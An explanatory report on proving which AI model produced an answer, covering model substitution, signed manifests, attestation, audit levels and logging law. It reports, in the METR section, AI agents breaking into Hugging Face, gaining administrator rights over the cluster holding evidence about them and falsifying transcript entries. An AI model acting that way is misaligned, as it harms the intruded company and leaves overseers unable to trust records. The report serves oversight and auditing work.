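# Verifiable records of AI model serving: signed logs, attestation and the confidentiality of weights

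## What it takes to show which model gave an answer

Most people who use a large language model send requests to a provider, the organisation that runs the model, and receive text back through an API, a programming interface that software reaches over the internet. A verifiable record of model serving is evidence that lets an outsider check which model produced a particular text, and under what settings. It can consist of signed documents, logs, reports from the hardware, or repeat runs of the same request. Guan (2026) notes in *AEX*, a proposal for signed API responses, that hosted APIs still offer little direct evidence even that an output belongs to the request the customer sent.

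Suppose a customer pays for a provider's largest model, receives a bad answer and suspects that a cheaper model wrote it. The provider looks up the request in its database and replies that the largest model did. An independent auditor checking this claim could not rely on the customer's saved copy of the answer or the provider's database record, because each side could have made up its own evidence.

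Model substitution means serving a different or cheaper model than the one claimed, or a lower-precision version of it. Suspecting it is reasonable, because it saves computing costs and the customer sees only text. Testing that text gives only limited evidence of which model wrote it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models to identify themselves, with and without a one-line instruction saying the model was Meta's LLaMA. The instruction made identification much less accurate for every model they tried. They also trained classifiers to tell a model's outputs from those of its quantized version, in which each of the model's internal numbers takes up fewer bits. The classifiers scored about 50%, no better than chance. A mismatch between outputs does not prove cheating either. When the same team ran Llama and Gemma models locally without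 random sampling, the outputs never exactly matched those of commercial APIs across 100 queries.

Larger audits find many deviations but cannot always identify the cause. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on hosted models, cites a mid-2024 audit by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models had output distributions that differed from those of Meta's reference weights. The results are worse for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) documents undisclosed substitution among these services. According to Guan, the 17 services in that audit appear in 187 research papers, and 45.83% of the endpoints evaluated failed a test of model identity.

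### Five claims in one sentence

The sentence "model M gave this answer" runs together five claims:

1. Weights: the model that ran had exactly these weights, the learned numbers that define it.
2. Configuration: it ran under these settings. The served configuration is everything that shapes an answer apart from the user's request, including the weights, their numerical precision, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the word fragments, or tokens, that the model reads), the inference software, the sampling settings, the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model), filters and routing.
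3. Output: the text in the record is the text the customer received.
4. Completeness: the provider has left no record out.
5. Time: the answer came when the record indicates.

A provider can serve the right weights with the wrong settings. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for checking model outputs, includes architecture and weights, precision, sampling settings and the random seed in the specification of a model run. For a commercial product, that list is incomplete. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, the programming assistant of the AI developer Anthropic, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to a lower default for how much the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning from the conversation, and a system prompt line that capped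 the length of its replies. Anthropic says the API and the inference layer were unaffected throughout, so a record of the weights alone would not have revealed these problems.

Zhou and colleagues give the first two claims a mathematical form. For every request x they require

D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε,

where S(x) is the probability distribution of complete outputs from the service as it actually runs, M\*(x) is the distribution that the contracted model would give under the published sampling settings, D is an agreed measure of distance, and ε leaves room for harmless numerical differences between machines. A second condition requires the bill to match the tokens that the service really consumed. A provider can meet both conditions and still have no way to prove it, because neither condition concerns records. The other three claims do.

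Gateways and filters complicate the output claim because they may redact, buffer or repackage a response before it reaches the customer. A faithful record of what the model produced can therefore differ from what the customer read. Guan proposes signing the request and output together, but states explicitly that this signature does not prove which weights ran or that there was no hidden prompt.

The records must be complete because a provider can substitute another model on only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), a statistical test for substitution, considers a provider that swaps in a cheaper model on each request with some probability, and treats low probabilities as the hard and economically relevant case. If a provider swaps models on 5% of requests and discards the records of those requests, the remaining records are all accurate but don't show the substitution.

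The timing of a record matters because a provider that writes one after a complaint can tailor it to that complaint. The same model name can also point to new weights from one month to the next, so an undated record may give the correct name without showing which weights produced the answer.

### Hashes, signatures and trusted hardware

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. With SHA-256, a common choice, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so whoever holds the hash can later recognise the exact input. A weight digest is the hash of a model's weight files, and changing a single bit in those files changes the digest. The digest identifies the files but does not show that anyone ran the model.

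A hash hides its input only if the input is hard to guess. Suppose a provider wants to fix, without disclosing it yet, whether it serves a model at 4, 8 or 16 bits per weight. If it publishes the hash of "8-bit", an outsider can hash all three candidates and see which one fits. So the provider first draws a long random string, the salt, and publishes

C = SHA-256(salt ‖ "8-bit"),

where ‖ means joining the two strings. The value C is a salted commitment. It is binding, because the provider cannot later find a salt that makes C fit "4-bit", and it is hiding, because the outsider does not know the salt. To open the commitment, the provider reveals the salt and the setting, and anyone can recompute C. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposed auditing scheme, relies on a published hash commitment to bind a provider to one reference model while the weights stay secret.

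A digital signature identifies who vouched for a statement, which a hash or commitment alone does not. The provider signs a statement such as "request 4471, output 2cf24dba…" with a private key and publishes the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody changes 4471 to 4472. A valid signature shows that the provider vouched for the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the provider can also sign a false statement. Guan concedes this for *AEX*, where a dishonest signer's signature proves only that this signer signed.

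A Merkle tree lets one short value stand for many records. With four records A, B, C and D and a hash function H, the provider hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains:

root = H( H(H(A) ‖ H(B)) ‖ H(H(C) ‖ H(D)) ).

To prove that C is among the four records, the provider supplies C and two hashes, H(D) and H(H(A) ‖ H(B)). The checker recomputes the root from these and compares it with the published one. The proof grows by one hash each time the number of records doubles, so a tree over 10 million records needs about 24 hashes per proof. The root fixes which records are in the tree, but a checker can't use it to detect a record that the provider left out before building the tree.

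All of these tools work on data that the provider supplies, and none of them covers the computation itself. A trusted execution environment (TEE) does, by running the computation in a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator should be unable to read or change. An administrator who copies the memory of an ordinary server gets prompts and weights, but should get only encrypted bytes from a TEE.

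Remote attestation gives a distant customer a report on what is running inside the TEE. The hardware hashes the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. If the published server program hashes to 2cf24dba… and the report contains 185f8db3…, the operator loaded something else. Cai and colleagues say this shifts trust from the provider's honesty to the hardware manufacturer's integrity. But Zhou and colleagues point out that a customer can neither switch on a TEE nor check its attestation unless the provider makes them available. Their survey covers 50 defences, and customers cannot adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware ones on their own.

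### What an ordinary server log is worth

Providers already keep logs, but an ordinary log entry does not prove any of the five claims, even if it is accurate. An entry might read "7 October 2026, 14:03:11, request 4471, model M-large, 500 tokens". The model name is a string that some program wrote, perhaps by copying it from the customer's own request. It does not identify particular weights, and the entry omits most of the configuration. If the log holds the output, the provider can edit it after a complaint. The provider can also delete entries without an outsider noticing, and it sets the clock that supplies the time.

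*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposed standard that includes signed certificates for model outputs, calls such logs "self-certifying" because the organisation that produces the log also controls the system that could modify it. Signatures help somewhat. Once a customer holds a signed line, the provider can't quietly change it or deny issuing it, though the provider still chooses what to sign.

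Many of the mechanisms that regulators might hope to rely on have the same weakness. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use and finds commercial technology in production for fifteen of them. Ansari adds that this readiness holds only when the deployer cooperates. A log is good for debugging but fails as evidence when the party that wrote it is a party to the dispute. How much evidence a dispute requires depends on who is asking for it.

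### Kimi K2 and its vendors

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K2 model in 2025, so any company with enough hardware could sell access to it. Many did, and users began to report problems. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes inconsistent performance across vendors, with no easy way to check.

Moonshot's response was a public test, which Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* documents. The test sends each vendor 4,000 requests and looks at tool calls, the structured messages with which a model asks outside software to do something, such as run a search. It yields two main numbers. The first is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which measures how far the vendor's copy calls tools on the same requests as Moonshot's own API. The second is the share of tool calls that have a valid format. Because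 the model's answers vary from run to run, Moonshot's API does not agree perfectly even with itself: on the K2-0905 version it averaged 84%, and Moonshot AI treats anything above 80% as acceptable. Some of the results of 15 November 2025 for that version were:

| Provider | F1 score | Tool calls made | Valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (reference) | – | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | at least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
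| Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 71.96% |
| Groq | 69.52% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.60% | 644 | 84.47% |

Together's endpoint called tools at about the right moments but got the format wrong more than a quarter of the time. Groq's had the opposite fault. Either fault could come from a quantized model, an old software version, a wrong setting or a different model altogether, and the results don't show which. Moonshot AI attributes a significant portion of the early complaints to misused sampling settings in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, its later account of the project. It then found subtler differences, which it calls widespread, between its own API and those of third parties.

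A weight digest can match even when the serving software makes a model perform much worse. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recounts an attempt to run Moonshot's published K2 weights on vLLM, a popular open-source serving engine. The weights, and so their digest, were the same in every run, but the first produced only 218 valid tool calls, against 1,286 on Moonshot's API. Much of the shortfall came from the chat template, the code that turns a conversation into the single text the model reads. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only the template options that the model's files explicitly declared, so it silently dropped one that K2 needed. The prompt then stopped before the marker that opens the model's turn, and the model continued the conversation in plain text. After Moonshot corrected the template, the count rose to 1,007. Part of the remaining gap arose because vLLM lacked a component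 of Moonshot's API that restricts the model to tools the customer has offered.

Moonshot's scores deserve some caution. The company sells access to K2 and grades its competitors against its own service. It has also published half of the test requests, so a vendor could recognise them and treat them with special care, a tactic that Cai and colleagues call benchmark evasion. A score also describes an endpoint only during one test, so a customer cannot use it to determine what produced a particular answer the week before.

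### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, describes three overlapping bugs that intermittently degraded the answers of its Claude models in August and early September. None of the bugs involved an outside vendor's copy of a model. Karvonen and colleagues combine two of them in their summary, but the causes were separate.

On 5 August Anthropic's systems began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming version with a much longer input limit. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change sent many more to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong kind of server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period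 had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

Two more faults appeared in the last week of August. A misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A change to the code that selects each next token exposed a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most probable token. Whether this bug occurred depended on factors such as which operations ran before it and whether engineers had debugging tools on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

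Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared, and put its main fixes in place between 2 and 12 September. It says the delay arose because its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, each bug showed different symptoms on different platforms, and its privacy controls kept engineers from reading the conversations that had gone wrong. A log line naming Claude Sonnet 4 could have been accurate for every misrouted request. But a record of the server configuration behind each answer might have let engineers sort the complaints without reading any conversations. Customers could also have used it to find which of their answers were affected.

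The postmortem also states that Anthropic never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. This may well be true, but customers can't check it, so an honest provider under suspicion needs verifiable records as much as its customers do.

### An example provider

The resources needed to keep such records depend on volume. This section uses the example of a hypothetical provider that answers 10 million requests a day, with 500 output tokens per answer. That makes 3.65 billion requests a year and 5 billion output tokens a day, or an average of about 116 requests and 58,000 output tokens per second.

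At this scale, a mechanism that adds data for each token needs far more storage than one that adds data for each request. Storing a 32-byte SHA-256 hash for each request would add 320 megabytes a day, while storing one for each token would add 160 gigabytes. The answers take up about 20 gigabytes, at roughly four bytes of English text per token. Even a small error rate would also affect many answers. Anthropic's routing bug began at a rate of 0.8%, which would affect 80,000 of the example provider's answers a day. In its worst hour the rate reached 16%, which would affect about 67,000 answers in that hour.

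## Deciding what the record must prove, and to whom

The designer of a record must first decide who will rely on it and which adversary (a party that might make the record false) it must withstand. Evidence that holds against a strong adversary costs more and requires more cooperation from the provider.

### Who relies on the record

Customers usually care about particular answers. If a hospital disputes one of the 10 million answers that the example provider gives in a day, it needs evidence of the weights, configuration, output and time for that request, and has little use for the other records. The hospital also has its own copy of the exchange. Zhou and colleagues define the dishonest provider as an adversary that sees everything inside the service but not the customer's local state, so the provider cannot secretly alter a receipt stored on the hospital's disk.

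A safety auditor needs to know the weights and configuration of both the model it tested and the model customers get, for as long as its findings are meant to hold. If an auditor spends two months testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks and the provider then relaxes one of its filters, the findings no longer describe the system customers use. The auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement and examine material that customers never see.

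Regulators tend to ask about a provider's conduct over months. For these questions, completeness is the hardest of the five claims to establish, because the provider can choose which records to hand over.

A court may hear a dispute over a model's answer years later, with experts on each side attacking the other's evidence. By then the provider may have retired the model and replaced its signing keys, so the record has to include whatever a checker will need. But a court can order disclosure, so a salted commitment made on the day of the answer may be enough for it, even if the customer can learn nothing from the commitment at the time.

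### Five adversaries

A careless provider can keep inaccurate records without meaning to deceive anyone. When Anthropic's routing bug sent requests to misconfigured servers, a log that copied the model name from each request would have shown nothing unusual, even if it had been signed. A provider can guard against such errors by generating the record from what the server actually loaded, for instance by hashing the files at start-up, rather than from a label in a settings file.

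A cost-cutting provider has a motive to substitute a cheaper model, and it controls the signing keys, the log and the clock. A check that detects substitution only some of the time can still deter such a provider if the expected penalty exceeds the saving.

A rogue insider is an employee, or an intruder with an employee's access, who swaps weights or edits logs without management's knowledge. The provider is then a victim, so it has reason to cooperate. It can have one group of people sign records and another change servers, and it can deposit hashes of its log with an outside party so that no single account can secretly rewrite old entries.

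Resellers and routers, including the shadow APIs, sit between the customer and the company that runs the model. A reseller's own signature doesn't protect the customer against the reseller, but the original provider's does if it covers the request as well as the output. If it covered only the output, the reseller could buy one genuine answer and reuse it, with the provider's signature, in reply to a different question.

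Unlike the other adversaries, a government could tamper with chips before they reach the data centre or order a provider to sign false statements. Few commercial disputes require a record that can withstand this, but governments that use records to check each other's compliance with an agreement would need one.

### Four levels of assurance

Auditors of AI companies have to decide how much of what a company tells them to believe. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how much confidence an audit of a leading AI developer can give. Each level rests on a different assumption about the company's honesty:

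| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | The company's statements, largely at face value | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The sampled areas are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud |
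| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Compromised monitoring, collusion, tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Well-studied cryptography, but not the company's honesty | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen |

The cost figures are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought that heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

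At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust and needs stronger evidence. An auditor at AAL-1 works mainly from API access and the company's own statements. At AAL-2 the auditor also develops "statistical model signatures" to confirm that the audited models are the ones the company has deployed. These are measurable patterns in a model's behaviour, not digital signatures, and the auditor can look for them again in the public service. AAL-3 adds logs with cryptographic proof of origin, and AAL-4 adds hardware attestation and tamper-evident logging across the company's infrastructure.

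A statistical match is good evidence that a provider has not deployed the wrong version by mistake. A provider trying to cut costs could recognise the auditor's requests and send only those to the audited model, but AAL-2 assumes that it does not. An AAL-2 report therefore offers little assurance to a customer who suspects deliberate substitution. The levels also rate confidence in a company's overall safety and security, so even a favourable report at a high level does not by itself establish which model wrote a given answer.

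### Findings that lapse when the system changes

A model can become riskier without any change to its weights when a provider enables a new tool, relaxes a filter or changes how it routes requests at certain times of day. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and warn that it can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each certification specify the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the way customers reach the model. After a material change, the certification would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed it. Information security and aviation already have similar rules, but AI systems change far more often than most regulated products, and there is no agreement yet on which changes are material.

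Signed records could automate part of this. An auditor could include the hash of the tested manifest in the certificate, and the provider could include the hash of the current manifest in every receipt. Anyone holding both could then compare the hashes to see whether the certificate covers a particular answer.

Comparing a single hash would be too strict, however. Fixing a typo in the system prompt would change the hash just as replacing the weights would, so a provider that adjusts its configuration daily would lose its certificate daily. Hashing each part separately would help, along with a rule about which parts may change without review, but such a rule is hard to write. The changes behind the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 included a default setting and one line of a system prompt, and a rule that exempted small edits might well have allowed both.

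A proposal from 2026 would tie a provider's published safety tests to the model it later serves. It concerns the system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model, and it has three steps:

1. The provider makes a hash of each deployed version part of the model's name, and runs the model deterministically, so that the same request always gives the same output and a checker can replay it.
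2. It carries out the tests for the system card inside a trusted execution environment, which produces full transcripts, hashes of the inputs and an attestation.
3. It places a copy of the deployed system, with the same hash, in escrow (the custody of a third party), and commits in advance to the conditions for its release. One possible condition is that public models already exceed it on every risk that the developer tracks.

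After the release, anyone could recompute the hash and replay the tests. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could link particular outputs to the committed model. These proofs can show that a computation was correct without revealing the secret data used in it.

This would be a large improvement on a bare version name, but each step leaves a gap. A provider can print the right hash in the model's name while running something else, and outsiders cannot replay anything until the weights are released. The attested transcripts are complete for the run they record, but a provider could run the tests ten times and publish the best result unless it had to register each run before starting it. The escrow may also open too late, since a release several years away does little for a customer with a complaint this year. Until then, the escrow holder has another copy of the weights that thieves could target.

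### What the law requires

Neither the logging articles of the EU AI Act nor the audit provisions of the new Illinois law require cryptographic evidence of which model produced an answer.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the company that puts such a system on the market to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the system. The articles do not mention hashes, signatures or attestation.

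These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The articles would also miss many providers. If a recruitment firm builds a screening tool on the example provider's API, the firm must make sure that the tool logs events, but it may have no control over the provider's internal serving records. The firm's log could show when the tool ranked an applicant without identifying which weights were used. Storage is hardly an obstacle, since one hash for each of the example provider's requests would take up about 59 gigabytes over six months.

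Two technical standards are meant to fill in the detail of Article 12. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and the European one, EN 18229-1, was still at the enquiry stage. The European draft's topics include how to implement logging, which events to log and what to monitor once a system is on the market, according to VDE, a German engineering association. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* describes the international draft as a set of common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. Neither description mentions cryptographic evidence, but both are summaries, and the detailed clauses could still require it.

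The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls SB 315 the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. California and New York have similar transparency laws without that requirement.

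The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on its safety framework, the published document that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The developer must grant access to everything reasonably necessary for this, but it may limit that access to its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. State officials receive a redacted version, and DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full one, so the regulator may know less than the auditor, whom the developer pays.

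The Act's audit provisions require the lead auditor to sign the report, but they do not require the developer to log individual answers or prove which model gave them. An auditor could still ask for serving records as "reasonably necessary", for example to confirm that a promised filter was running. If the developer keeps only an ordinary log, the auditor will have to rely on it.

Zhou and colleagues find the same gap more widely. They compared seven groups of frameworks and regulations, clause by clause, with their list of security goals, and none covered service integrity (whether customers get the model and the bill they agreed to) from the customer's point of view. Researchers have also paid little attention to the problem. Only 13.3% of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues surveyed deal with service integrity, availability and cost, or accountability.

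### A review that depended on the provider's records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the access OpenAI provided and the limits of the records.

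Three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers raised concerns about completeness, OpenAI supplied 1,196 more, some of them duplicates, using a simple search for any agent that had used the agents' main communication channel. The combined set held about 1,300 transcripts. The reviewers also received 1.2 million entries from that channel and spoke with nine researchers in some depth.

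The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, or retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR considers being able to run every model involved necessary for a thorough investigation. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

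To test whether the records were complete, METR's reviewers picked 100 messages at random from the channel and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it, because many had small gaps. This is a good check, and stronger than OpenAI's assurance alone, but both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI, so the comparison would not have detected an agent whose messages and transcript had both been deleted.

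The reviewers were less able to establish that the records were intact. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction. But in more than 7% of the transcripts, the agents themselves had falsified some entries as small tests, which METR found easy to spot. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI collected the channel's messages, agents had also gained administrator rights on the cluster that ran the channel. METR thought it unlikely that they had materially altered the messages, but could not rule it out. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the reviewers reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

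Like a rogue insider, the agents had access to the systems that held the evidence against them. If OpenAI had sent a hash of each batch of messages to an outside party as it arrived, METR could have checked whether anyone had changed those batches before 20 July. The hashes would also have established the latest time each batch could have been created. They would not have exposed the entries that agents falsified as the system recorded them, because a false entry produces a valid hash too.

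METR's analysis also depended on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated much of the work to agents running this model, which had taken part in the incident. METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled them.

### Matching the evidence to the dispute

The table below sets out the claims that each relying party needs, with the adversary most likely to matter in each case.

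| Relying party | Adversary | Claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| Customer disputing one answer | Cost-cutting provider | Weights, configuration, output and time for that request |
| Customer buying through an intermediary | Reseller or router | Weights, configuration and output, with the original provider's signature |
| Customer asking which answers a fault affected | Careless provider | Configuration and time for each of its requests |
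| Safety auditor at AAL-2 | Careless provider | Weights and configuration, from the test until the findings lapse |
| Safety auditor at AAL-3 or AAL-4 | Cost-cutting provider or rogue insider | All five |
| Incident investigator | Rogue insider, including an AI agent | Output, completeness and time |
| Regulator | Cost-cutting provider | Weights, configuration, completeness and time |
| Court | Either party to the dispute | Weights, configuration, output and time for the disputed request, still checkable years later |
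| Government checking an international agreement | Another state | All five, without trusting hardware that the other state could have altered |

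## Describing the served model and its settings in a signed manifest

Almost every party in the table above needs evidence of both the weights and the configuration. A manifest is a signed document that covers both. It lists the parts of a served configuration, usually by their hashes. The provider writes one manifest for each configuration, and millions of answers can refer to it by a single hash.

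### Why a model name is too coarse

Customers already refer to models by name, but many names are aliases that the provider can point at a different model at any time. OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" stands for a model that ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists its release on 28 May and updates on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October, so an answer labelled "chat-latest" could come from any of at least four fixed versions, called snapshots. Google's auto-updated aliases move to each new stable model, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*.

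The model behind an alias can also depend on where customers connect and what access they have. In Claude Code, "opus" means Opus 5.5 on Google Cloud's Agent Platform but Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry, according to Anthropic's documentation. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* states that, for customers with special access for security work, the model behind an alias can change and depends on the access OpenAI has approved.

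Some providers promise not to change the model behind a name. Anthropic says that from its 4.6 generation onward, each model ID refers to one snapshot, and that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing ID. Customers cannot currently check this. If Anthropic signed a manifest for each ID, two manifests with different weight digests under the same ID would prove that it had broken this promise.

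Even a fixed model name leaves much of the configuration unspecified. The alias in OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* points by default to the snapshot gpt-5.6-sol, but with safeguards adjusted for defensive security work, so customers can reach one snapshot through two names with different filters. One name can also cover different refusal behavior, since OpenAI serves GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals on security topics if the customer has a particular approval and turns the option on for that request. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna without changing the model names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

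One model name may also cover versions with different numerical precisions. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves open models inside TEEs, points out that a provider could silently quantize a model or shorten its context window when traffic is heavy. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a separate signed record for each quantized version, containing the hashes of the original and quantized weights, the quantization method, and the size of the rounding errors in each layer. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, and it expired on 2 October 2026.

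### When a second model takes over

Two models can contribute to one conversation, or to one answer. Anthropic's recent models come with safety classifiers that can decline a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how a customer can have the API retry a declined request on another model within the same call. The customer either lists up to three fallback models or lets Anthropic choose one based on the reason for the refusal. Anthropic does not publish this default routing for each model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar switch that users of the Claude app can opt in to.

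If the API is streaming the answer, a classifier may interrupt the first model after that model has sent some text, and the fallback model then continues from that text. The stream's opening message names the model the customer asked for, so the customer has to read a marker in the middle of the response, or the usage data at the end, to learn which model finished the answer.

After a switch, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, provided they also allow fallback. These responses carry no marker of the switch, because no model declined the request, but they still name the model that served them. Anthropic calls this routing best-effort and warns that the API may try the original model again at any time. A customer can therefore follow every switch by checking the model name in each response. But the response fields are unsigned,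 so a saved copy would be weak evidence in a dispute.

When OpenAI's monitors flagged GPT-5.3-Codex traffic as a cybersecurity risk, OpenAI rerouted it to the older GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, API request logs showed which model had responded, but at first only a test version of the Codex command-line program notified users of the rerouting. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead runs an extra safety check and may offer a retry on a faster, less capable model. It says this control will not make Codex switch models silently.

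Intermediaries add their own fallback rules. A company can put Cloudflare's gateway between its software and several AI providers, and Cloudflare's *Fallbacks* explains how the gateway can switch to another model or provider when a request fails. No provider's manifest covers that rule, so the gateway would need to sign its own manifest.

### Making the manifest

The first step is to list the parts of the served configuration. Every field should appear even when empty, because a provider that omits a field makes no claim about it. If a manifest contains "adapters: none" and the server was using an adapter, the provider has signed a false statement.

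Next, the provider fixes the order of the files and the encoding of the text, because changing either one changes the digest. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) extends Sigstore, a public system for signing software, to models. Its tool hashes a model's files in alphabetical order of their full paths. For settings, "temperature 1" and "temperature 1.0" mean the same thing but have different hashes. A canonical encoding prevents this by allowing only one way to write each setting. Sharif's draft calls for hashing the weights "in canonical order" but does not define that order, so two implementations that follow the draft could produce different digests for the same weights.

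The third step is to hash each part. Weight files can be huge, so the tool by Meiklejohn and colleagues can cut them into chunks C₁ to Cₙ, hash the chunks in parallel, and compute

H( H(C₁) ‖ H(C₂) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ) ).

The manifest has to state the chunk size, which is 1 GB by default, because a different size gives a different digest for the same file. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, hashing a 1 TB file took 800 seconds, about a fifth of the time needed to save it. Hashing the 2,276 GB of files for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model tested, took about 32 minutes. A provider hashes the weights once per release and can reuse the digest when it edits a system prompt.

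The provider then combines the hashes and signs the result. If hᵢ is the hash of part i, then

m = H( h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ hₙ ) and s = Sign(private key, m).

The value m identifies the whole configuration. The provider can show an auditor one part, such as a filter, along with the hashes of the others, and the auditor can recompute m without seeing the rest. A safety certificate can list only the hashes of the parts relevant to it. Any secret part that outsiders might guess needs to be hashed with a salt.

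If a dispute surfaces late, the public key needed to check a manifest's signature may no longer be online. In Sharif's scheme, a root key that lasts for years certifies manifest-signing keys that last for months, and these certify answer-signing keys that last for days or weeks. After replacing one of the short-lived keys, the provider keeps the old public key online for a recommended 30 days and then moves it to its own archive. A customer who expects to need the evidence in court should save the public keys and their certificates along with the manifest.

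Finally, the manifest needs a start time and an expiry time. Sharif's deployment record has only a start time, so it would remain formally valid long after the provider had changed the model. A short validity period limits how long an outdated manifest can circulate, but it requires the provider to sign new ones more often.

A manifest for M-large, the model in the earlier example of a log entry, might look like this, with invented hashes cut to eight characters:

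| Part | Entry | A change it would record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e90b2; SHA-256, 1 GB chunks | A cheaper model under the same name |
| Adapters | None | Extra weights that alter the model's behaviour |
| Tokenizer and chat template | d2084fa6 | A dropped template option, as with Kimi K2 on vLLM |
| Precision | 8-bit weights, 16-bit arithmetic | Quantization to 4 bits |
| Engine | Version 3.2; program and launch options 58bb13c7 | A new compiler bug |
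| Sampling and reasoning defaults | Temperature 1.0; top-p 0.95; reasoning effort high | A lower reasoning default, as in Claude Code |
| System prompt | Salted commitment e05b7719 | A new cap on the length of replies |
| Safety filters | Cyber classifier 3f9d62ce; threshold 0.80 | A relaxed filter |
| Fallback | If the cyber classifier declines: M-medium, manifest 9b04e7d1. Otherwise none | Rerouting to a model not listed here |
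| Valid | 7 to 14 October 2026, 00:00 UTC | – |
| Previous manifest | 16c8ad35 | – |

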